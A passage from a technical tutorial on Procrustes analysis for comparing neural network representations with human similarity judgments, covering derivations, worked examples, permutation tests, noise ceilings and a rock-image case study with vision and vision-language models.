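where tr, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best rotation is the one that makes tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible. This trace is also the sum of the dot products xᵢ·(yᵢQ). It is large when each network point lies in the same direction from the center as its human counterpart, and points far from the center count most.

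The singular value decomposition finds the maximum. It writes any table as a product UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The diagonal entries d₁, d₂ and so on are the singular values, and none is negative. Applied to XᵀY, it gives the answer in four steps:

1. Replace XᵀY with UDVᵀ, so the trace becomes tr(UDVᵀQ). Moving the first matrix in a product to the end doesn't change the trace, so this equals tr(DVᵀQU).
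2. Call the last three matrices W = VᵀQU. The trace is then d₁w₁₁ + d₂w₂₂ + …, using only the diagonal entries of W.
3. W is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its columns have length 1, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the trace can't exceed d₁ + d₂ + ….
4. The trace reaches that limit when W has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which happens when Q = VUᵀ.

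Lawrence and colleagues use this argument instead of older proofs based on calculus. If some singular values are zero, more than one Q may reach the limit, but all give the same mismatch.

### The best scale and M²

Let S be the sum of the singular values. With the best rotation in place, the mismatch is ‖X‖² + s²‖Y‖² − 2sS. This is a parabola in s, and its lowest point is at

s = S / ‖Y‖²

Substituting this scale leaves a mismatch of ‖X‖² − S²/‖Y‖². Dividing by ‖X‖² gives the Procrustes distance:

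M² = 1 − S² / (‖X‖²‖Y‖²)

The fitted network points have a squared spread of S²/‖Y‖², which is the amount subtracted from ‖X‖². The squared spread of the human points therefore divides, as in a regression, into a part that the network reproduces and a part that it misses. M² is the missed share, and the Procrustes fit, 1 − M², is the reproduced share. The worse the match, the more the best scale shrinks the network points toward the center, and at M² = 1 the best scale is zero.

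### A square and a rectangle

Suppose people judge the similarity of four objects: a red cup, a blue cup, a blue bowl and a red bowl. To these people, a change of color matters as much as a change from cup to bowl, so the human points form a square. A network with two features gives the points in the third column.

| Object | Human point | Network point | Centred | Turned | Scaled by 0.6 | Squared mismatch |
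|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (−1, 2) | (2, 1) | (1.2, 0.6) | 0.20 |
| Blue cup | (−1, 1) | (4, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−2, 1) | (−1.2, 0.6) | 0.20 |
| Blue bowl | (−1, −1) | (6, 1) | (1, −2) | (−2, −1) | (−1.2, −0.6) | 0.20 |
| Red bowl | (1, −1) | (6, 5) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (1.2, −0.6) | 0.20 |

The human points are already centered at the origin. The center of the network points is (5, 3), and subtracting it gives the fourth column. The squared spreads are ‖X‖² = 8 and ‖Y‖² = 20.

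Each entry of XᵀY multiplies one human column by one network column and adds up the products over the four objects. The human horizontal coordinate and the second network feature, for instance, give 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8. The whole table is

| XᵀY | Network feature 1 | Network feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human horizontal | 0 | 8 |
| Human vertical | −4 | 0 |

Its singular values are 8 and 4. In the decomposition, U leaves the axes where they are and Vᵀ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), so Q = VUᵀ has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). It sends a point (a, b) to (b, −a), a quarter turn clockwise, which produces a rectangle with its long side horizontal. The best scale is (8 + 4)/20 = 0.6, and

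M² = 1 − 12²/(8 × 20) = 1 − 144/160 = 0.10

The last column of the objects table confirms this. The red cup's human point is (1, 1) and its fitted network point is (1.2, 0.6), so its squared mismatch is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. The squared mismatches for the four objects add up to 0.80, which is 10% of 8.

All four objects contribute equally to the mismatch, which comes from the network's treatment of color. The network puts the red and blue cups 4 apart but the red cup and red bowl only 2 apart, whereas people put both pairs the same distance apart. A single scale factor can't correct both distances. The best one, 0.6, leaves the red-blue distance 20% too large and the cup-bowl distance 40% too small.

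### Tracing the mismatch to objects

An object can account for a large share of the mismatch even when the network places it correctly. For example, another network might place three of the objects exactly where people do but put the red bowl at (3, −3) instead of (1, −1). The singular values are again 8 and 4, but the squared spread is 22, so M² is 0.18. The red cup and blue bowl have the largest squared mismatches, 0.56 each. The misplaced red bowl has only 0.26, and the blue cup has 0.07.

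The stray red bowl shifts the network's center toward itself and reduces the best-fitting scale, which moves the other points off their targets. A safer check is to recompute M² with each object left out in turn. M² drops to zero without the red bowl but stays above zero when any other object is left out. With hundreds of objects, a single stray point affects the fit less, so its own share of the mismatch identifies it more reliably.

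### Reflections

The matrix Q = VUᵀ can be either a rotation or a reflection. Its determinant, a single number computed from the matrix's entries, is 1 for a rotation and −1 for a reflection. In the worked example the determinant is 1, so allowing only rotations would give the same result.

Suppose the network had produced the mirror image, with the red cup at (6, 5), the blue cup at (6, 1), the blue bowl at (4, 1) and the red bowl at (4, 5). Every distance between objects is the same as before, and with reflections allowed M² is still 0.10. If reflections are not allowed, the best rotation comes from reversing the sign of the smallest singular value, so S is 8 − 4 = 4 instead of 12, and M² rises to 1 − 16/160 = 0.90. Gower proposed this way of excluding reflections, and ten Berge (2006) proved that it gives the best fit among true rotations. Gower's 1975 description reverses the sign of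 the smallest nonzero singular value, but if one of the singular values is zero, reversing its sign instead leaves S unchanged.

Whether to allow reflections depends on what the points represent. MathWorks' MATLAB manual page *procrustes* compares the handwritten letters b and d. The distance is 0.02 with reflections and 0.34 without them, so someone who wants to tell the letters apart needs the distance without reflections. In MDS, a configuration and its mirror image fit the data equally well, so a comparison of people and networks should allow reflections.

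Whether to allow reflections matters less when the network has more dimensions than the human configuration. After padding, XᵀY has at least one singular value of zero, so a rotation can fit as well as a reflection. In the same way, a cardboard b on a table becomes a d if someone lifts it and turns it over.

### Symmetry and normalization

In the worked example, fitting the network to people has a best scale of 0.6 and leaves a squared mismatch of 0.80. Fitting people to the network has a best scale of 1.5, which is not the inverse of 0.6, and leaves a squared mismatch of 20 − 144/8 = 2.00. The raw mismatch also depends on units. Multiplying the human coordinates by ten would multiply the 0.80 by a hundred without changing either shape.

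Dividing each mismatch by the squared spread of its own target removes both problems, since 0.80/8 and 2.00/20 are both 0.10. Crosilla's review of the method, *Procrustes Analysis and Geodetic Sciences*, credits this measure to a 1974 paper by Lingoes and Schönemann. Their first attempt made the raw mismatch symmetric, but the result still depended on the target's size, so it couldn't show whether a network fits one group of people better than another.

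Scaling both configurations to a squared spread of 1 before the fit gives the same M². The *procrustes* function in SciPy, a Python library, does this and then rescales the second configuration again during the fit. The second rescaling is necessary because the best scale for an imperfect match is always less than 1. For the square and the rectangle, this scale is 0.95.

### Rotation without scaling

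Researchers can also leave out the scale and keep only the shift and rotation. The smallest squared mismatch is then ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2S, which is 8 + 20 − 24 = 4 in the example. The distance is its square root, 2. This distance is the same from X to Y as from Y to X, and Williams and colleagues use it as one of their metrics for comparing networks.

Without scaling, the Procrustes distance counts differences in size as well as shape. MathWorks fits two figures of five points, one about twice as large as the other, and gets a distance of 0.006 with scaling and 0.28 without it. Including size can be useful when both configurations share a unit, as when two people place pictures on the same screen and one spreads them more widely. Ratings and activations share no unit, so without scaling the distance would mostly reflect the range of the activations.

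One solution is to first scale both configurations to a squared spread of 1. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compares networks with a squared distance of this kind and notes that it lies between 0 and 2 for normalized data. In the example, this distance is 2 − 2 × 0.949 = 0.103, almost the same as M². The two measures differ more for poorer matches. When S/(‖X‖‖Y‖) is 0.5, this distance is 1 and M² is 0.75.

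### The angle between two shapes

The ratio S/(‖X‖‖Y‖) is the cosine of an angle θ, which is another measure of mismatch. If all the coordinates of a centred configuration with a squared spread of 1 are written as one long list, they define a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Rotating the configuration moves that point around the sphere, and θ is the smallest angle between two configurations that any rotation or reflection can achieve. For the square and the rectangle, θ is 18.4 degrees. Since M² = sin²θ, θ and M² rank networks in the same order.

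θ has the advantage of being a true metric. It is zero only for identical shapes, it is the same in both directions, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. M² can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose we compare the square with two rectangles lengthened along the color dimension, one twice as long as it is wide and the other seven times. M² is 0.10 from the square to the shorter rectangle and 0.10 from the shorter rectangle to the longer one, but 0.36 from the square to the longer one. The corresponding angles are 18.4, 18.4 and 36.9 degrees, and before rounding the first two add up to the third.

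Gower gave a short proof of the triangle inequality for rotation without scaling, and the same reasoning works for angles. After we rotate A and C separately to fit B, the distance between A and C is at most the sum of their distances from B. Rotating A to fit C directly gives a distance that is no larger.

Williams and colleagues extended this to a family of shape metrics that allow different kinds of alignment. The permitted transformations must leave distances unchanged, and it must be possible to undo and combine them. A later paper, *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023), covers networks with different numbers of units and shows that the triangle inequality still holds.

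Violations also occur in real data. Williams and colleagues tested the score 1 − cos θ, which skips the conversion to an angle. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in a violation. In one layer of a large collection of artificial networks, violations involved about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs. Clustering methods often rely on two things close to a third being close to each other, so violations matter to researchers who cluster many networks by similarity. M² is adequate for comparing one network with people, and it is easier to interpret as a share of the spread.

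### Many observers at once

Averaging everyone's ratings before MDS produces a single human configuration. The alternative is to build one for each person and align them all. Gower's generalized Procrustes analysis does this by fitting every configuration to their shared average, the consensus:

1. Centre every configuration, and multiply all of them by one common factor to give a convenient total squared spread.
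2. Rotate the second configuration to fit the first and average the two. Rotate the third to fit that average, update the average, and continue through the rest.
3. Rotate each configuration to fit the current consensus, then compute the consensus again.
4. Rescale each configuration to fit the consensus, keeping the total squared spread constant, and update the consensus.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the mismatch hardly changes.

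Without the condition in step 4, the procedure could reach a perfect fit by scaling everyone's points down to zero. The mismatch never rises from one step to the next, but Gower didn't prove that the procedure always converges and reported only that it did in practice. In 1977, Ten Berge proposed an alternative that rotates each configuration to fit the sum of the others.

In Gower's example, three judges scored nine beef carcasses on seven characteristics. After alignment, the consensus accounted for 80% of the squared spread within the judges' scores. One judge produced 40% of the remaining mismatch, and the judges agreed least about the fifth carcass. With similarity judgments, the same breakdown would show which people and which objects depart most from the average.

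Like averaged ratings, the consensus can hide a division among people. Suppose half of them treat color as twice as important as the difference between cup and bowl, while the other half do the opposite. The first group's configuration is a rectangle with corners at (±2, ±1), the second group's is a rectangle with corners at (±1, ±2), and the consensus is a square with corners at (±1.5, ±1.5). The network in the worked example is at a distance of 0.10 from the square, but it would perfectly match the first group's configuration and be at a distance of 0.36 from the second group's.

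Each person's mismatch with the square is the same size here, so Gower's breakdown would not reveal the split. Comparing people in pairs would reveal it, because M² is 0 for two people in the same half and 0.36 for two people in different halves. Gower describes applying MDS to a table of such pairwise comparisons, which would place the people in two clusters.

### Scaling each dimension separately

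A more flexible fit rotates the network points and then multiplies each dimension by its own factor. Crosilla describes a method for this that Koschat and Swayne published in 1991. No single formula gives the best fit, so a program alternates between finding the best rotation for the current factors and the best factors for the current rotation.

Scaling each dimension by a separate factor is no longer a similarity transformation. In the worked example, halving the horizontal dimension of the turned rectangle produces the human square exactly, and the mismatch falls from 0.10 to 0. The network still gives color twice as much importance as people do, but the mismatch no longer reflects this difference. A fit with separate factors can therefore show that the network contains the right dimensions, but not that it gives them the right importance.

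Standardizing the columns beforehand can have the same effect unintentionally. Stata's *procrustes*, a statistics manual, advises standardizing variables measured on different scales, and MathWorks gives similar advice, which makes sense for height in centimeters and weight in kilograms. In the example, however, the two network features have standard deviations of 1 and 2, so standardizing them turns the rectangle into a square and M² falls to 0. The columns of an MDS configuration should never be standardized, because they share a unit and their unequal spreads show how much each dimension matters.

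Weighting the objects changes how much each one influences the fit, but the transformation is still a similarity transformation. Researchers might give less weight to objects with few judgments. They can also weight objects by accident, because duplicating a point increases its effect on the fit, according to SciPy's manual. Five nearly identical pictures of a mug would count almost five times as much as one.

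### One name, several numbers

Software packages and papers use the word Procrustes for several of these quantities. SciPy returns M² as the "disparity", and MathWorks returns it as the squared Procrustes distance. According to the manual page *Procrustes Rotation of Two Configurations and PROTEST*, the R package vegan returns the raw squared mismatch by default. This value depends on the order of the two tables, and users have to request the symmetric version. The package's significance test, protest, instead reports √(1 − M²), which is cos θ. The Python research library nidl also returns a cosine, which it calls "Procrustes similarity".

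| Quantity | Worked example | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| M² | 0.10 | SciPy, MathWorks, vegan's symmetric option |
| Raw squared mismatch, network fitted to people | 0.80 | vegan's default |
| Raw squared mismatch, people fitted to network | 2.00 | vegan's default, order reversed |
| Distance without scaling | 2.00 | Williams and colleagues |
| Cosine | 0.95 | nidl, vegan's protest |
| Angle | 18.4°, or 0.32 radians | Williams and colleagues |

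Papers vary in the same way. *Soft Matching Distance* says the most common definition is probably the unsquared distance after rotation alone. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) reports the cosine as a similarity and the angle as a distance. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) converts the distance to a score where 1 is a perfect match. If a right angle counts as 0 on that score, the example gets 0.80. Its raw mismatch in vegan is also 0.80, but a higher mismatch means a worse match.

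Even the symbol M² doesn't reliably indicate whether the distance is normalized. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) defines M² as the raw mismatch, without dividing by the target's spread, but calls it "Procrustes disparity", which is SciPy's name for the normalized version. The paper reports an average of about 0.010 for language models' representations of numbers in different tasks. Readers can't compare that figure with anyone else's unless they know whether the code followed the printed formula or normalized the data first.

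Centered kernel alignment, another score for comparing networks, has the same problem. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that programs for computing it could give different results under the same name. A published comparison should therefore state the formula, whether the fit included scaling and reflections, and how the researchers normalized the data. The square and the rectangle also provide a quick test of any software, since a function that computes M² returns 0.100 whichever comes first.

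## Judging whether a distance is small

M² runs from 0 to 1, but no value on that scale separates a good match from a poor one. For example, comparing the 3-4-5 triangle of cup, mug and hammer with a network that places all three equally far apart gives an M² of only 0.08, even though the network's distances don't show which two objects are most alike. With 360 objects, 0.08 would be a very close match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* states that representational similarity has "no ground-truth scale".

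Researchers compare M² with two reference values: the distance between unrelated configurations and the distance a perfect model would have from noisy human data. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, built both from recordings of mouse neurons. They compared different neurons' responses to different images for a true similarity of zero, and the same neurons' responses to two showings of the same images for a true similarity of one. When comparing people with a network, shuffling the object labels gives the first reference value, and measuring the agreement between two groups of people gives the second.

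### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test shows how small M² gets when the pairing of human and network points is arbitrary:

1. Compute M² with every object correctly paired.
2. Put the rows of Y in random order, so that people's cup might face the network's hammer.
3. Find the best rotation and scale again, and compute the new M².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times.
5. Count the shuffles with an M² as small as the real one or smaller, add 1, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

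Adding 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible orders, so p can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p is 0.001. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* recommends at least 200 shuffles. The refit in step 3 is essential because each shuffled configuration must be rotated to its best fit, just as the real one was. The MDS does not need repeating, because shuffling changes which points correspond but not the shape of either configuration.

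Ecologists call this procedure PROTEST, short for Procrustean randomization test. Peres-Neto and Jackson (2001, *How well do multivariate data sets match?*) found in simulations that it was at least as powerful as the Mantel test, which shuffles one table of dissimilarities and correlates it with another. Oksanen's *procrustes {vegan}* documents an R version that bases the test on the cosine. Using M² instead would give the same p-value, because both statistics rank the shuffles in the same order.

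The square and rectangle from the worked example show why the number of objects matters. Four objects have 24 possible orders. Eight of these orders only rotate or reflect the square, so they give the original M² of 0.10. Another eight give 0.60, and the last eight give 0.90. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or 0.33, so the match is not statistically significant, even though the network reproduces 90% of the human spread.

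If researchers try several layers and report the best, they have to select the best layer again for each shuffle. For each shuffle, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* applies the same shuffled order to all the layers and takes the best score. It then compares the real best score with the best scores from the shuffles. Searching through many subsets of features creates the same selection bias on a larger scale.

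### How much fit chance produces

The average fit over all possible shuffles has simple bounds. When one of two centred columns is shuffled, their squared dot product is on average the product of their squared lengths divided by n − 1. Summing over all pairs of columns shows that the squared entries of XᵀY add up to ‖X‖²‖Y‖²/(n − 1) on average.

That total is also the sum of the squared singular values, d₁² + d₂² + …. The Procrustes fit uses S², the square of their sum, which is never less than the sum of their squares and never more than k times it, since at most k singular values are above zero. Dividing by ‖X‖²‖Y‖² gives

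1/(n − 1) ≤ average chance fit ≤ k/(n − 1)

If the network has fewer columns than the human configuration, p replaces k. For the square and rectangle, the limits are 0.33 and 0.67. The three possible fits are 0.90, 0.40 and 0.10, and their average is 0.47.

Random features can bring the fit up to the upper limit. The squared distance between two objects is a sum of p separate contributions, one per feature. When the features are independent and p is very large, these contributions average out, and all the objects end up almost equally far apart. The centred table then satisfies YYᵀ ≈ cI for some constant c, where I leaves every centred column unchanged. It follows that ‖Y‖² ≈ c(n − 1) and that the singular values of XᵀY are √c times those of X. If σ₁ to σₖ are the singular values of X, the constant cancels:

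chance fit ≈ (σ₁ + … + σₖ)² / [(n − 1)(σ₁² + … + σₖ²)]

Each σ² is the squared spread along one human dimension. If all k dimensions have the same spread, the numerator is k²σ² and the denominator is (n − 1)kσ², so the chance fit is k/(n − 1). For eight equal dimensions, that is 0.28 with 30 objects and 0.02 with 360. If each dimension has half the squared spread of the one before, eight dimensions give the same chance fit as about 5.1 equal ones.

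| Objects | Eight equal human dimensions, all features | Spread halves with each dimension, all features | Eight equal dimensions on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 360 | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.016 |

The last column applies when researchers first reduce Y to k columns. Pospisil and colleagues derive a limit for two unrelated systems with the same number of dimensions, and it implies a chance fit of about 0.72k/n when k is large and n is much larger. The fit is lower because the singular values are now unequal, with some close to zero, so their sum is smaller for the same sum of squares. Reducing Y removes about a quarter of the chance fit.

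These figures assume that the features are independent of the objects and of one another and all vary by similar amounts, but real activations are correlated. If most of the spread in a network's features lies in one or two directions, the chance fit is closer to 1/(n − 1), however many features there are. For random features, p matters little once it is many times k. The derivation is shorter when p is large enough to make the objects equidistant, but the fit is close to its limit at much smaller p. The formulas are useful for planning a study, and the shuffles give the chance fit for the actual data.

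Chance agreement looks more impressive when reported as a cosine. A chance fit of 0.28 corresponds to a cosine of 0.53, so someone using R's PROTEST with 30 objects and eight equal dimensions could get 0.53 for a network with random features.

### Published warnings about small samples

Pospisil and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. The best rotation has many parameters, and with few objects it can line up both accidental and shared patterns. In their simulations, the usual estimate was most inflated when the true similarity was low, and the error grew quickly with the number of dimensions. They saw the same upward bias when they compared two image classifiers on small samples of pictures. The bias also depended on how evenly each network's activity was spread over its dimensions, so a difference in that spread alone could give two networks different scores.

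Worst-case bounds imply that halving the error takes about four times as many objects. One proposed estimator is less biased but much more variable. For groups of 40 mouse neurons and 400 images, its confidence intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, and with about 2,800 images they still ran from roughly 0.25 to 0.75.

Ogidi, Eramian and Stavness (2023), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning Methods for Image-Based Plant Phenotyping*, repeat the warning and use 25,000 pictures for each comparison. Studies of human similarity can't use nearly that many, but they don't need to, because both warnings concern comparisons between systems with many dimensions. A human configuration with eight dimensions keeps the average chance fit below 8/(n − 1), even if the network has thousands of features. With 360 objects the chance fit is small, but with 30 it could account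 for half of a reported fit of 0.5.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for chance by rescaling the score. If c is the fit that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated fit is (fit − c)/(1 − c), or zero when the fit is below c. For an observed fit of 0.50, the calibrated fit is 0.23 if c is 0.35, as might happen with 30 objects, and 0.48 if c is 0.03. Unlike the original fit, the calibrated fit is not a share of the human spread, so it should accompany M² rather than replace it.

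### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model of human similarity would not reach M² = 0, because the human points contain noise. To estimate this noise, researchers split the people at random into two halves, build a configuration from each half's judgments, and compute M² between the two. They repeat this for many random splits and take the median.

This distance is too pessimistic as a target for the network. Each half has only half the data, and both configurations are noisy, whereas a perfect network would be noise-free and would be compared with the configuration from all participants. Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) correct for the halved data in *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which compares networks with monkey neurons. They split 119 neurons in half 10,000 times, correlated the two tables of dissimilarities, and adjusted each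 correlation with the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the full set from the agreement between halves.

The same formula gives an approximate ceiling for the Procrustes fit. Suppose M² between the halves is 0.36, so the fit is 0.64 and the cosine is 0.8. If each half's configuration is the true one, with a squared spread of 1, plus independent noise with a squared spread of e, the cosine between the halves is 1/(1 + e), so e is 0.25. Averaging the halves cuts the noise to 0.125, and a perfect network's fit to that average is 1/1.125, or 0.89. Spearman-Brown gives the same result from the cosine, since 2 × 0.8/(1 + 0.8) = 0.89. The lowest distance to expect is therefore 0.11, compared with 0.36 between the halves.

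The calculation assumes the rotation absorbs no noise. With few objects it absorbs some, which makes the halves agree too well and the ceiling too high. MDS can also turn noisy judgments into distortions that aren't independent of the true shape, so 0.89 is an estimate and a network could exceed it slightly.

A network at the ceiling may still differ from people in ways the data are too noisy to reveal, and collecting more judgments would raise the ceiling. Averaging can also hide divisions among people even when the ceiling is high, because two random halves of a divided group contain similar mixtures of its subgroups and so agree closely.

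### Bootstrapping over objects and people

A single M² also needs a margin of error. Bootstrapping estimates it by resampling the original sample with replacement, usually thousands of times, and repeating the analysis on each new sample. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. *Visuo-haptic processing of unfamiliar shapes* (2023) bootstraps the Procrustes fit between a known arrangement of shapes and configurations from children's judgments. The average distance was 0.11 when the children saw the shapes and 0.38 when they felt them.

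Researchers have to choose whether to resample people or objects. Resampling people, then averaging their judgments and repeating the MDS, shows how much M² would change with a different group of participants. To see how much it would change with different pictures, researchers resample objects, keeping each object's human and network points together. They need the interval over objects to support a claim about objects in general, and it can be wide even when the interval over people is narrow. This can happen when everyone agrees about 30 objects but the network happens to match their judgments well on those 30.

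When objects are resampled for Procrustes analysis, some appear two or three times and others not at all, and the repeated objects get extra weight in the fit. With random features and many objects, this roughly doubles the chance fit, from 0.02 to 0.04 for 360 objects in eight dimensions. With 30 objects the distortion is much worse, and the whole interval may lie below the true distance. Repeatedly analyzing random subsets without duplicates is a useful check, although smaller subsets also have a higher chance fit.

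To compare two networks, researchers should compute both distances on each bootstrap sample and look at the difference. Both distances come from the same objects and people, so much of the sampling variation cancels out. Separate intervals for the two distances can overlap even when one network has the smaller distance in almost every sample.

### Control models

A network's distance can be smaller than the distances obtained with shuffled labels for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. Controls that use the same pictures help separate these reasons, provided they are pooled, centred and reduced to columns in the same way as the trained network's features.

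An untrained network has the same layers and filter sizes as a trained one but random weights. Unlike the random features described earlier, its activations are still similar for pictures that look alike. Kalfas and colleagues used this control when they compared networks with monkey neurons on 64 abstract shapes, using RSA. In the deep convolutional layers, the correlation with the neurons was about 0.60 for trained networks, close to the noise ceiling, and about 0.40 for untrained ones. Training made no difference in early layers, so a good fit there comes from the network's architecture. Only the gain in later layers is evidence that learning to classify pictures made the network more like the brain.

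Raw pixels are a simpler control, in which each picture becomes one row of brightness or color values. In the same experiment, the dissimilarities between pictures in untrained networks resembled those computed from raw pixels. If pixels fit the human points as well as the trained network does, people may have judged mainly outline or color, or the picture set may be too uniform to test anything else.

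The third control uses only category labels. It has one column per category, with 1 for objects in that category and 0 for the rest, so all animals share one point and all tools share another. Its fit shows how much of the human configuration a model can reproduce without distinguishing between objects in the same category.

### What a significant result leaves open

Suppose people judge 30 animals and 30 tools, and the difference between the two category averages accounts for 30% of the squared spread in the human points. The category labels alone then have a Procrustes fit of exactly 0.30. Shuffling the labels gives an average fit of 1/59, or about 0.017, so they pass the permutation test easily. A network that separates animals from tools could pass in the same way, even if it arranged the animals at random among themselves.

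Large samples make the permutation test even easier to pass. With 360 objects, a fit of 0.05 can be highly significant even though the network leaves 95% of the human spread unexplained. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports a comparison of vision networks with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures, in which all 204 pairs of models passed the test. For 48 of the pairs, a Procrustes score had a correlation of 0.89 with the language model's capability, which suggested that more capable language models match vision networks more closely. After correction for chance and for picking the best layers, the correlation fell to 0.39.

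Shuffling objects only within their categories, animals with animals and tools with tools, solves the category problem. Every shuffle then preserves the difference between the categories, so a network can fit better than the shuffles only by placing individual objects correctly. For the labels-only model, these shuffles swap identical points, so M² never changes and p is 1. R's PROTEST can run this version, since Oksanen describes an option for specifying which shuffles to allow.

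The result of the stricter test depends on how the categories are defined. If the animal category includes both birds and mammals, a network can pass by separating the two. Finer categories rule this out but leave fewer possible shuffles, and an object alone in its category never moves. Researchers can also subtract each category's mean from both tables and recompute M², which measures how well the network matches the arrangement within categories.

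When a set contains several photographs of each object, the shuffle should move each object's photographs as a block. With five photographs of each of 40 objects, shuffling all 200 separately would break up groups that are close together in both the human and network data, and almost any network would pass the test.

### What to report

- The number of objects n, human dimensions k and network features p, and the number of columns of Y in the fit.
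- M², with its formula.
- The average M² after shuffling, the number of shuffles and the p-value, both for free shuffling and for shuffling within categories.
- The noise ceiling, with the number of people and splits, and whether it includes a correction for half-sized groups.
- Confidence intervals over objects and over people.
- M² for the untrained network, the pixels and the category labels.
- The number of layers and networks tried before choosing the one reported.

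## A complete comparison on rock images

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, published in October 2025 by Craig Sanders, Billy Dickson and three colleagues at Indiana University, covers a full comparison, from similarity ratings to a test on human behavior. It uses 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories such as granite, marble and obsidian. Rocks are a demanding test because they differ in many ways at once and few people know the categories, so raters rely mostly on appearance.

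### The human configuration

The human points come from Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Toward the development of a feature-space representation*. After some participants were excluded, 253 remained, who each rated 465 pairs of rocks from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). That makes 117,645 ratings for 64,620 pairs, or fewer than two per pair. A program drew the pairs at random, so about one pair in six probably got no rating. Each rock still appeared in about 650 ratings, so its position is measured much better than its distance from any one other rock.

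Nosofsky and colleagues fitted a metric form of MDS, in which rated similarity decreases linearly with distance. With eight dimensions, it explained 27.6% of the variance in individual ratings and 97.2% in the average ratings for pairs of categories. Six dimensions gave the best BIC, but the researchers kept eight because the extra two were easy to interpret.

To name the dimensions, the researchers had other people rate every rock on individual attributes. They then used Procrustes analysis to rotate the human points until six dimensions lined up with the ratings of lightness, grain size, roughness, shininess, organization (regular layers rather than jumbled fragments) and chromaticity (how colorful the rock is). Of the two remaining dimensions, one ran from green to red and the other seemed to reflect shape. The researchers later collected ratings of red/green hue, making seven rated attributes.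 The Procrustes fit scaled each dimension separately, but they removed the scaling afterwards, so the distances between the human points stayed the same.

Correlations between the six dimensions and the corresponding direct ratings ranged from 0.65 for roughness to 0.95 for lightness, with grain size at 0.79. Two ways of measuring the same attribute in people can therefore disagree noticeably, which is useful to remember when a model's correlation is below 1.

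### Three kinds of model

Sanders and colleagues compared these points with three kinds of model. The first was the vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and replies in text. They showed each model all 64,620 pairs of rocks, one pair at a time, and asked it to rate their similarity from 1 to 9. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they averaged the 20 most likely answers, weighted by probability, to get finer ratings than whole numbers. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues had already recovered the color wheel from GPT models' similarity ratings in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024).

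GPT-4o used the low end of the scale more than people did, so the researchers also tried a prompt that encouraged ratings near the middle. Ratings from the two prompts correlated at 0.92. They gave almost the same configuration because nonmetric MDS uses only the order of the ratings. The figures below are for the original prompt.

CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions. The researchers ran each rock image through only the part of the model that processes pictures, then took the Euclidean distances between the resulting rows of numbers. They did the same with ordinary image classifiers, using the features just before the output layer. These classifiers included ResNets, which are deep convolutional networks, and vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and aren't convolutional. ResNet-50, which they followed throughout the study, has 50 layers and supplies 2,048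 features, each the average of one feature map.

Nonmetric MDS then turned each model's table into eight-dimensional points. The human points came from a different form of MDS, which could add a little to the mismatch. A bigger difference is that a vision-language model receives both rocks together, whereas CLIP and the classifiers process each rock alone. Sanders and colleagues suggest that comparing the rocks directly helps the vision-language models. These models also differ from ResNet-50 in size and training, so their better results can't be attributed to any one cause. Distances between activations inside a vision-language model would be a fairer comparison with ResNet-50's distances.

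### Agreement on each dimension

The researchers aligned each model's points with the human ones and correlated the 360 coordinates on each dimension. The targets were presumably the coordinates from the human MDS, because the published caption calls them "human-rated dimensions" but nobody had rated the eighth dimension.

| Human dimension | ResNet-50 | CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o, 8 dimensions | GPT-4o, 10 dimensions |
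|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.689 | 0.861 | 0.919 | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Grain size | 0.755 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| Roughness | 0.560 | 0.601 | 0.564 | 0.697 | 0.730 |
| Shininess | 0.711 | 0.840 | 0.860 | 0.912 | 0.911 |
| Organization | 0.567 | 0.652 | 0.717 | 0.795 | 0.819 |
| Chromaticity | 0.655 | 0.763 | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.846 |
| Red/green hue | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.745 | 0.320 | 0.798 |
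| Eighth (perhaps shape) | 0.407 | 0.569 | 0.621 | 0.684 | 0.714 |
| Mean | 0.544 | 0.651 | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.827 |

ResNet-50 does best on grain size, where its correlation of 0.755 is close to the 0.79 correlation between the human points and people's ratings. It also recovers much of shininess and lightness, but its correlation on red/green hue is effectively zero. The main advantage of judging the alignment one dimension at a time is that it shows these differences, which a single distance for the whole configuration would have hidden.

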